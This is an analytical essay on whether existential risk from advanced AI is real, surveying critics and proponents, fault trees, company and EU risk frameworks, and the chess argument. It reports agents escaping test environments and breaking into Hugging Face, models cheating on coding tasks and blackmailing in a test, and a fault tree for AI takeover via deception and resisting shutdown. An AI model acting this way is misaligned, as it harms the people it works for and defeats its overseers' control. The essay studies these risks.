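# Is the existential risk from advanced AI real? The causal routes from capable systems to catastrophe

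## What does it mean to say that the causal route is missing?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. A collapse would be unrecoverable if, for example, the survivors' descendants never rebuilt cities or organised science. Humanity would permanently lose control over its future under a dictatorship that AI had made impossible to overthrow, even if everyone had enough to eat. A war that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild and decide what to do next.

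For years, the usual answer to warnings of this kind was that AI was too primitive to worry about. Around 2008, most computer scientists thought the worry "comically premature", as one of them, Scott Aaronson, recalled in his 2025 blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post is about the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out such warnings at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Many critics now grant that AI systems are becoming very capable, but they deny that anyone has shown how this capability would lead to catastrophe.

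### The terms of the argument

A causal route is a chain of events leading from capable AI systems to an existential catastrophe. Each step in the chain is a link, and each link needs its own evidence. When a dam fails, the links might be heavy rain, a jammed spillway, water pouring over the crest and a flood in the valley, and the best rainfall records in the world will not establish that the spillway jams. Writers on AI risk have proposed four main routes:

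- AI systems escape human control, gather resources and stop people from taking control back.
- AI causes a disaster, or helps someone to cause one, and the disaster kills everybody.
- A small group, a junta for instance, gains control over everyone else by means of AI systems that do what the group wants (concentration of power).
- AI replaces human work in the economy, culture and government, and humanity loses influence step by step with no attack or plot, much as voters might if a state no longer needed their labour or their taxes (gradual disempowerment).

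In this debate, capability means what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to attempt it. Power is the ability to change the world despite resistance, which takes resources, access and cooperation as well as capability. A system that writes flawless banking software has a capability, but it has power over a bank only if it can get into the bank's computers, and even then the staff may lock it out.

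An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps towards a goal. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip compares flights, picks a hotel and pays. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. In a small example, a coding agent rewrites the tests so that its own faulty program passes them. Loss of control is a worse condition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. An agent that has copied itself onto machines nobody can trace might meet that description, but not one that misbehaves only until an engineer switches it off. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very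 different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to make money on the stock market would both do better with more computers, and neither would make much more progress if someone turned it off.

### The objection in 2023

Noah Smith, who writes about economics, put the objection bluntly a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith (2023) argued that there was "no plausible mechanism" by which large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, could end humanity. He listed ways in which the species could die within a short time, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and asked what a program that only produces text could add to each. He argued that letting a chatbot's answers decide a missile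 launch would be absurdly stupid, that robots do not act on paragraphs of prose, and that a terrorist could learn from a chatbot only what a determined search of the literature would turn up anyway. He also argued that if talk alone could bring people to destroy the world, some cult or despot would eventually do so without a machine.

The argument is narrower than the slogan, because Smith granted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do everything humans can, "might kill us". Readers complained in the comments that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the chatbots of the day. The argument's main premise, that language models only talk, lasted about three years. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith (2026) says he had missed that computer code is also a language, so the same models can write programs and run them as agents. He now worries that the software farm machinery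 depends on could fail or start working against its users after people have lost the skill to repair it. His greatest worry is a terrorist who uses AI to make engineered viruses. He still thinks an army of robots is some way off, since AI will need humans to act for it in the physical world for years. Technology has since supplied the step that Smith could not find in 2023, which is a reason to put a date on any claim that a link is missing.

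Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, made a broader claim that year. After reading the literature, he wrote that he did not "see a pathway from AI to extinction", or to the end of civilisation. His remark concerns AI in general, so the arrival of coding agents does not overturn it as it overturned Smith's premise. But it gives people who think the risk is real little to respond to, because Shermer did not say which step in the published accounts fails.

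In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in scaling AI models, and Yudkowsky demanded a complete shutdown. Aaronson, who was then spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, replied in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*. He wrote that the story that starts with training the next model and ends with the death of his children had "a few too many gaps for my aging, inadequate brain to fill in". He could imagine ways to complete it, but he could just as easily imagine a story in which GPT-5 rescues the world from human stupidity, and he did not see why the first story should be a thousand or a million times more likely than the second.

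His view has changed since. In 2025, when he had a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Aaronson wanted governments to become more cautious, though a large part of him still protested that "there must be practical bottlenecks" that they had not fully accounted for. Then, on 15 September 2026, Aaronson (2026), in the *Archive for the 'The Fate of Humanity' Category* of his blog, wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes, "and you and I were wrong about it". He was moved by news that AI agents had broken out of containment and that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He recalled that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists named events like these as the time to panic. He did not fill the gaps of 2023. The early part of the story had come true, which is strong evidence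 about the early links but much weaker evidence about the last link.

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. This gave critics a specific text to dispute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the March letter, did not.

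Within days, a professor of AI replied in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that the signatories had given "no tangible scenario" for extinction. The professor thought only one of the eight risk categories on the Center's website, the use of AI for weapons, had any clear connection with extinction. Even there, the Center's main worry seemed to be chemical weapons, which international law already bans. Altman had not given the US Senate a tangible scenario that month either. Senators asked twice for his worst case, and he answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". The professor supported reducing the risk, but thought those who assert a connection with extinction should have to spell it out. That seems a fair demand of people who ask governments to rank a danger beside nuclear war, and their 22-word statement was too short to meet it.

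### The dispute of September 2026

Three years later a resignation brought the argument to a mass audience. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake, and objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

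One of Coxon's sentences comes close to describing a causal route. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI would soon mean superhuman systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". This connects capability to power but doesn't explain how that power would lead to catastrophe. For a wider public, he said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from" *Terminator*.

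Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed him almost at once. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Because he leads that work, his admission about the plan is first-hand testimony. The percentage is a personal judgement, and his post gave no calculation or chain of events to support it.

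Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* on 10 September, after Coxon told the television presenter that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus presumes that machines will eventually be superintelligent, but he does not believe that they are trying to take over now or will be in the near future. Even if they were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, he argues, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He has never seen anyone in Coxon's camp, including Coxon, take up that question "with nuance and sophistication". The best attempt he knows is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He also doubts that technical staff at AI companies know much about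 how wars go.

Marcus still worries about AI. His first reaction to Coxon was that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but gave a disconcerting and plausible picture of how people inside the two companies think (quoted by Josh Marshall in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Talking Points Memo, 2026). In October he predicted on television that AI would lead to deaths and called for more regulation (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

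Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, disputes the first step in the causal chain. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence. In Newport's view, nobody knows how to build it, it may not be possible, and simply making language models larger will not come near it. The companies answer that their models will design better models, which Newport regards as a speculation from the 1960s that lets people skip the technical details. He does expect harm, but predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" in the near future. He drew that expectation from an episode that summer, when OpenAI's hacking experiments with AI agents led to attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

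Newport's confidence about the technology fits poorly with the events of the same week. Aaronson lists a series of long-standing problems that AI, or mathematicians working with it, solved within about a month. A field that is many key innovations away from superintelligence might still produce a solution to Navier–Stokes, since mathematics is only one kind of cognitive work. But anyone who places the limit of language models well short of superintelligence now has to say where that limit is, and Newport doesn't.

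A month later, the science writer Philip Ball made a different complaint. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) wrote that the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate more than the numbers and probabilities. He said that the industry had set the terms, and that journalists had assumed the people who make the technology must know best and had hardly asked where the claims came from. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter could only express astonishment. Ball is right that skill in building AI systems does not make someone an authority on epidemics or coups, but a claim that comes from the industry and suits it could still be true.

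### Four claims in one objection

Critics who say that the causal route is missing can mean any of four things, and most of them mean more than one.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has described a route | Shermer; the professor in Freethink; Smith in 2023, for language models only | A description that runs all the way to the catastrophe |
| A described route lacks a link | Aaronson in 2023; Marcus, on the step from superintelligence to extinction; Newport, on superintelligence itself | An account of that link, and evidence that it could hold |
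| The route leads to serious harm but not to an existential catastrophe | Newport; Marcus, as Moriarty reports; the professor in Freethink, on most of the listed risks | A reason to expect the harm to become total or permanent |
| The route is coherent but lacks evidence | Marshall in Talking Points Memo; Aaronson in 2023, on the two equally easy endings; Ball comes nearest to this one | Observations that favour the route over its rivals |

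The claim that nobody has described a route is no longer literally true. Yudkowsky and Soares described one all the way to catastrophe, and Smith has since sketched several. Critics who repeat the claim today usually mean that some step in the published routes fails, and it matters which step.

Newport and Marcus, who published on the same day, say different links are missing. Proof that a company had built superintelligence would refute Newport but wouldn't answer Marcus's question. A missing link also blocks only the routes that depend on it. If Newport is right, every route that requires superintelligence is closed for a long time, but a junta with obedient AI systems might cause a catastrophe without it, and so might an economy that slowly stops depending on people.

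Whether a harm is severe enough depends on the threshold. The 2023 statement set it at extinction and Hubinger at the death of all humans, and their critics understandably replied on those terms. But existential catastrophe is a wider category. The list that the professor in Freethink examined included oppressive regimes and humans becoming unable to govern themselves. These could happen without killing anyone, and either would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent. Marcus calls the concentration of power in the AI companies highly dangerous. A few rich companies are far from permanent rule over everyone, but the concentration he describes could be an early stage of one of the four routes, even though he denies that anyone has made sense of another.

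The complaint about evidence is the hardest to answer. Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, asks where insiders' probability estimates come from, and suspects that the people who exchange them have no framework for assigning such numbers. Hubinger does not answer this in his post. There is other evidence, since agents have escaped from test environments and models have solved famous problems, but it bears on the beginning of a route. Nobody can observe an existential catastrophe and then report on it, so evidence for the later links has to come from partial cases, such as past coups and epidemics, and from how AI systems behave in tests.

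## Must the route be known for the risk to be real?

Engineers had to judge the risk of disasters that had never happened well before AI risk was widely debated. In the 1970s, governments wanted to know how dangerous nuclear plants were, but there had been too few reactor accidents to calculate a rate. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two risk analysts who worked on that problem, gave their field its usual definition of risk in a 1981 paper, *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They wrote that stating a risk means answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? The risk is the full list of answers, written as triplets ⟨s, p, x⟩, where s is a scenario, p is its likelihood and x is the damage.

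By this standard the critics of AI risk have a point. Evan Hubinger gave a likelihood of more than 10% and described the damage, but gave no scenario. But Kaplan and Garrick also considered how an opponent of nuclear power could always object that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the frightening ones are those nobody has listed. They answered by adding an entry for everything the analysts had not thought of, then asking what probability the evidence supported for it. Ordinary risk analysis can therefore include a scenario that nobody can describe, provided that the analyst gives it a probability and explains the basis for it.

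### What a route has to contain

Engineers often break a disaster down with a fault tree, a method that Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the disaster at the top and works downwards, asking at each level what would be enough to cause the thing above. Where several events must all happen, an AND gate joins them. Where any one of several would do, the gate is an OR. A small tree for AI agents escaping human control might look like this:

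- AI agents take control from people for good. This needs all of the following (AND):
  - The agents pursue something that people do not want.
  - The agents gain enough power to resist people, in any of these ways (OR):
    - they take over computers and the machines that computers run;
    - they pay or deceive people into acting for them;
    - people hand them authority willingly.
  - People fail to stop the agents, for either of these reasons (OR):
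    - nobody notices in time;
    - people notice but cannot act together.

Engineers use the term "minimal cut set" for a combination of bottom lines that is just enough to cause the disaster. This tree has six, because it has one motive, three ways to gain power and two ways for people to fail (1 × 3 × 2). Each cut set is a candidate causal route. Showing that a takeover is possible requires making one of the six credible, while a critic who wants to rule it out has to block all six, either one at a time or by refuting something they all share. Cal Newport disputed a shared condition when he denied that anyone knows how to build superintelligence. Noah Smith argued against the routes one at a time in 2023, but his list left out computer code.

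The three conditions in the tree above would explain a takeover but not why it would be permanent. The tree also needs a fourth condition, that people never regain control, and critics look for this kind of gap. Leaving out a condition under an AND makes the disaster look more likely than it is, while leaving out an alternative under an OR, as Smith did, makes it look less likely. Much of the disagreement over missing routes is between people who worry about the first mistake and people who worry about the second.

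### Companies and regulators already ask for a route

The demand for a route has moved from essays into AI companies' rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which capabilities need special safeguards, lists five tests that a risk must pass before OpenAI tracks it closely. The first is plausibility, which means it must be "possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" that advanced AI enables. The harm must also be severe, measurable by testing what models can do, impossible to cause with the tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. In April 2025 three areas passed all five tests: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

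Some of the areas that did not pass are close to the escape route, including a model's ability to survive on its own, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI judged that its threat models for this ability (its accounts of how the harm would come about) were "not yet sufficiently mature", so it put the ability on a list of Research Categories and undertook to develop those threat models further. This meant the risk was not among those OpenAI tracked closely, but OpenAI treated the lack of a worked-out route as a reason to do research, not as proof that there was nothing to find. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had included a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns", which is the same idea as Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry.

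OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much lower than the one in the public argument. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A pathway to that much harm can satisfy the framework without answering Gary Marcus's question about human extinction.

OpenAI has since decided that the framework no longer fits its systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was replacing it, after one unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, seemed to be at or near the highest threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that got out because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. The 2025 framework had already described the general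 danger of a capable model getting past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, but a written route is only useful to people who believe their own system can follow it.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies start with a risk and then specify the pathways to it. The chapter is part of a code of practice, which the Commission released in July 2025 to help AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Companies that sign must analyse four risks, whether or not they have a pathway in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They develop scenarios for each risk and then do risk modelling, which the Commission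 defines as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Finally, they estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical".

These are Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, but the chapter names the risk before anyone has found the route. It also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists do not yet have the data to assess fully. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to satisfy both the European code and a California law. In it, the company says that it develops such scenarios and estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, but it calls most of its capability levels for that risk exploratory and says that they may change substantially.

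### Three ways to divide the chain

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who study global catastrophes, drew a full fault tree for superintelligence in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). They concentrated on a system that becomes superintelligent by improving itself. In their tree, catastrophe requires both that the system become strong enough to get its way against everybody else and that it then act unsafely. Below these conditions they placed features of the system itself and failures by the people who develop and manage it, and they marked where someone could intervene. They built the tree from the published literature, and like that literature, it is detailed about how such a system might arise and escape its restraints but much less detailed about how people would die.

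Ze Shen Chin, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, wrote *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) with the critics' complaint in mind. Chin found a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. To address this, Chin splits each of six commonly discussed risks, including a sudden and a gradual loss of control, into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is an attack, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A flowchart shows the steps between them. Chin treats the capability itself as the hazard because the same knowledge is also useful in medicine, and it does harm only when something else in the chain goes wrong.

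The method is good at showing where someone might intervene. It gives less support to the argument about extinction, because Chin defines a catastrophe as at least several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's political order, and treats existential risk as a subset. A causal chain can therefore end in a catastrophe that leaves billions of people alive.

Chin also points out that some disasters don't fit a simple chain of causes. In what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, every component works more or less as intended, but small failures interact to cause a disaster. For example, a disruption in a tightly run supply network can feed back on itself until the whole network stops. Fault trees handle such loops badly because the analyst has to lay out causes in one direction. This matters most for gradual disempowerment, where voters, firms and governments would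 each react to what the others had already handed over to AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), published a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation, is the most careful treatment of the end of the causal chain. It separates six transitions: a hazardous development in AI has real effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows, efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left fail, and the existential outcome arrives. The paper calls this sequence illustrative, since some transitions may happen together and some routes may join it late. But each transition needs its own argument, and evidence of severe harm, or of brilliant performance on a mental task, does not show that the next one will follow.

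They give permanent disempowerment a separate, shorter causal chain in which people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic means of getting it back. The argument depends entirely on the last step, because people who delegate decisions can usually take them back, replace the system or change the institution that uses it.

For AI systems that act on their own, the Sienickis list conditions such as capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and weak safeguards, but they deny that these form a universal checklist. A person can do great harm with a system that has almost no autonomy. They also decline to give a probability of extinction, which keeps them from making the causal chain look better supported than it is. Unlike Barrett and Baum, they include the step from catastrophe to extinction, where Marcus said the published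 accounts were thin. Including this step does not establish that catastrophe would lead to extinction, but it lets critics and proponents argue about the same causal link.

### Losing to a better player

Many people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think that those who demand a route misunderstand the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave their reply in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He could predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would beat a weaker player, even though he could not predict Kasparov's moves. Anyone who could predict the moves would play as well as Kasparov. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to a 10-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, one of the strongest chess programs of the day.

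Chess players often make predictions like this using the Elo rating system. A player rated D points above the opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, so players can apply it without predicting any moves. In fault-tree terms, the weaker player knows that the top event will happen without knowing which of the alternatives under the OR will cause it. Yudkowsky is right that people can have this kind of knowledge.

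Chess organisations calculate ratings from the results of past games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with a civilisation, so we have no results from which to calculate D. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* instead offered two further comparisons, the 11th century fighting the 21st and *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of humans, fighting *Homo sapiens*. These at least concern real power. But an army from the 21st century would arrive with aircraft and the factories to build them, so we could learn little from its victory about what intelligence can do for a side that starts without either.

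Chess also gives the two sides equal pieces. A grandmaster with only a king cannot win, however well they play, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Critics say an AI system starts in a similar position, with no land, no soldiers and no legal right to own anything. Defenders can reply that strong players do win after giving away a piece or two, and that companies are already handing agents passwords and budgets. This is a dispute about what resources an AI system has, and studying what agents can get access to will do more to settle it than thinking about chess.

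The rules of chess are also fixed. Both players know every legal move, they take turns, and neither can walk away, whereas people facing a dangerous AI could refuse to play, call in help or switch off the building's electricity. But an open-ended contest also gives the cleverer side more room, which weakens this objection. A chess player knows what every piece can do, while a 14th-century garrison commander who had never seen a cannon did not know that a stone wall could fail in that way.

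The chess argument supports only a conditional claim. If an AI system is working against people, is far better than they are at whatever the contest requires, and starts with enough resources to compete, then being unable to name its plan is no reason to feel safe. The conclusion depends on all three conditions, and the chess argument is not evidence for any of them.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, has less patience with this argument. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, written in the month of Coxon's resignation, he calls the appeal to unknowable plans an "annoying catch-22 paradox". As he describes it, only a superintelligence could tell us what a superintelligence would do, so asking a person is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh is right that this makes debate hopeless, since a critic who refutes one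 plan is told that the real plan would be cleverer. But a dog can die in a nuclear war it can't imagine, and the argument's conclusion could likewise be true however frustrating the argument is to answer. Walsh's own reassurance, that superintelligence is "perhaps some distance away", concerns an earlier link in the causal chain.

### Can anything count against the theory?

A more damaging charge is that believers have protected their theory from all evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world. Like most people who write about AI from inside the industry, they have a stake in the answer.

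Barnett and his colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about today's weaker systems. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, they argue, and people rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behavior is poor evidence about a system that companies trained to seem friendly. Barnett and his colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

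They criticize a theory of what goals AI systems develop, but the charge also applies to the chess argument. If believers in the risk don't have to name a plan, showing that a particular plan would fail can't count against their view.

The essay later appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical. The commenter wrote that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss the experiment as a toy. The first part of this reply concedes too much, because if a theory predicts good behaviour now and disaster later, no evidence from before the disaster can refute it. The second part is fairer, because someone who asks for evidence from weaker systems ought to accept some when researchers produce it.

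Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of troubling behaviour in real systems, including blackmail in a test and regular cheating on coding tasks, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six look human and so point to the opposite conclusion. If they are right, observations can count against the theory, so it is falsifiable. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares keep their predictions vague enough to fit any outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer this by saying in advance what they expect the next generation of models to do.

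Researchers could test the chess argument in the same way. It depends on the assumption that a large lead in ability is enough to win even without fixed rules, which they can check in smaller contests, such as defending a computer network or running a business against human rivals. If much more capable systems kept losing these contests to ordinary people with better access and more money, that would be evidence against the argument. A long run of wins would support it, but would not show that the same holds against a whole civilisation.

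### Cowen's request for a model

On the podcast *EconTalk* in May 2023, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, said that he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world was supposed to end, and that he could not find one despite some twenty years of serious discussion of the subject. Epidemics and climate change have many models, and even people who dislike them can see their assumptions and test their results against data. Cowen invited those who worry about AI to build and test such models instead of posting long arguments online.

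Taken literally, Cowen's complaint was wrong. Barrett and Baum had published their fault tree years before. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had divided the case for catastrophe into premises and given each a probability, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2022) had mapped how the main disagreements depend on one another. But Cowen had also asked for tests against data, and none of these works had passed one. An epidemiologist can fit a model to last winter's influenza cases and test it on this winter's, but there have been no AI takeovers to supply such data.

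For the same reason, putting the argument into symbols does not improve it much. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), and show that it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They point out that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can do the subtraction. A widening gap would not prove danger anyway, because the safeguards might have been stronger than necessary, and a constant gap might already be unsafe. The formula does little more than show researchers what they would need to measure.

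Cowen's request is still a good one to make of people who publish probabilities, because a fault tree with a number on every line lets readers find the line they reject. But whether someone can produce one is a poor test of whether the danger exists. A new disease would spread even in a country with no epidemiologists to model it.

### Why a detailed story persuades more than it should

People who supply a route face a different difficulty. Adding detail to a scenario tends to make it more convincing, but it also makes the scenario less likely to come true. This follows from a rule of probability: for any events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For example, someone might claim that AI will cause human extinction this century, then add that an escaped agent will do it, that the agent will have escaped from a company in California, and that the company will have ignored two warnings. Each addition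 excludes some of the futures in which the original claim comes true, and none adds a new one.

Yet each added detail also makes the story easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 by asking one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, even though relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters seem to have judged how coherent the story was instead of how many ways it could go wrong.

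One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. A reader who finds it gripping has learned that someone can describe a complete route to extinction, but very little about how probable extinction is. Likewise, a critic who shows that Sable's plan would fail has ruled out one route when there may be many. Writers on AI risk therefore get two conflicting complaints, that they have no specific scenario and that their scenario is far-fetched. A scenario like this is best read as one example of the routes that might exist, any one of which would be enough for catastrophe. Estimating the total probability across all the routes is a separate task, with its own problems about how to combine the probabilities of the links.

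Walsh lists five ways in which AI might kill everyone, roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, and says that the order also runs from least to most probable. His vaguest entry, that a superintelligence does it by means nobody can foresee, is narrower than the claim that AI kills everyone somehow, because it excludes all the ways that people have foreseen. It can therefore be less probable than a more precise entry without breaking the rule. Whether it is less probable depends on how much of the danger people have managed to imagine.

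People tend to underestimate causes that are missing from the list they are shown. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree of the reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each branch would be to blame. Some people saw a tree with several major branches missing. They should have moved the missing share to the line for "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it, and professional mechanics did much the same. Someone who finds a flaw in each of four published routes to an AI catastrophe and concludes that the danger is close to zero may be making the same mistake, by giving too little weight to routes that aren't on the list.

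### What follows from not knowing

A danger can be real when no one knows its route. The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed perhaps a third of the people there or more, and nobody alive then knew how. The medical faculty in Paris blamed a meeting of three planets. Justifying belief in such a danger is harder, but a record of outcomes can stand in for a mechanism. The physicians in Paris could count the dead, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who linked smoking to lung cancer in Britain in 1950, had hospital records long before anyone could explain how smoke causes a tumour. There is no such record for existential catastrophe from AI, so the case that the risk is real has to rest on the causal links between capable systems and catastrophe.

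Cowen, by contrast, argued in a March 2023 blog essay that nobody can foresee what a technology as large as AI will bring. He considered extinction a distant possibility, just as every other particular future is, and thought the world should go ahead. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship heading for Earth, Alexander wrote, nobody would conclude that it was safe just because they didn't know what was coming.

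Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't support a low probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't support a high one either. The starship frightens us partly because we have already seen it. The probability of Kaplan and Garrick's last entry, which covers everything the analysts missed, has to be based on something. For a nuclear plant, years of operation without a surprise are good evidence that surprises are rare. Such years are weaker evidence for AI, because next year's system will not be the one that behaved well this year. The break-in at Hugging Face also shows that a developer can misjudge even its current system. This justifies giving the entry more weight for AI than for a reactor, but it is not nearly enough reason to expect extinction.

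If a route to catastrophe involves an opponent much more capable than people, it is unfair to demand the opponent's moves in advance. But a believer in the risk still needs evidence on whether such an opponent will exist, whether it will have a motive, how much access people will give it and whether humans could survive the result, because these are questions about the world as it is or as people are making it. The chess argument does not apply to routes without a superior player. Someone who fears a coup by a small group with obedient AI systems, or an economy that slowly stops needing people, has to explain how it would happen, as a historian would explain a past coup or the decline of a guild.

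Not knowing the route also limits what people can do, though less than one might expect. A health ministry cannot stockpile a vaccine against a disease that nobody has described. But many routes in a fault tree depend on the same few conditions, and preventing one of those conditions also blocks routes that nobody has identified. A company that can reliably detect and shut down a runaway agent is safer from every plan that needs the agent to keep running, including plans that no one at the company could have thought of.

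## Why would an AI system act against people?

A takeover by AI agents requires, before anything else, that the agents pursue something people do not want. In films the reason is usually hatred or a wish for freedom. Researchers who take the risk seriously have a duller explanation, in which the agent is only trying to finish its job. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning roughly like this:

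- Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so an AI system may end up with goals that differ from theirs.
- Whatever its goals are, the system will achieve more of them if it keeps running, keeps the same goals and gains resources.
- When people notice that the system is not doing what they meant, they try to shut it down or change it, which gives it a reason to resist.
- If the system is by then far more intelligent than people, it wins.

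The last step is about power. The others are about motive, and critics have attacked each of them.

### How training misses its target

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe two ways this can go wrong.

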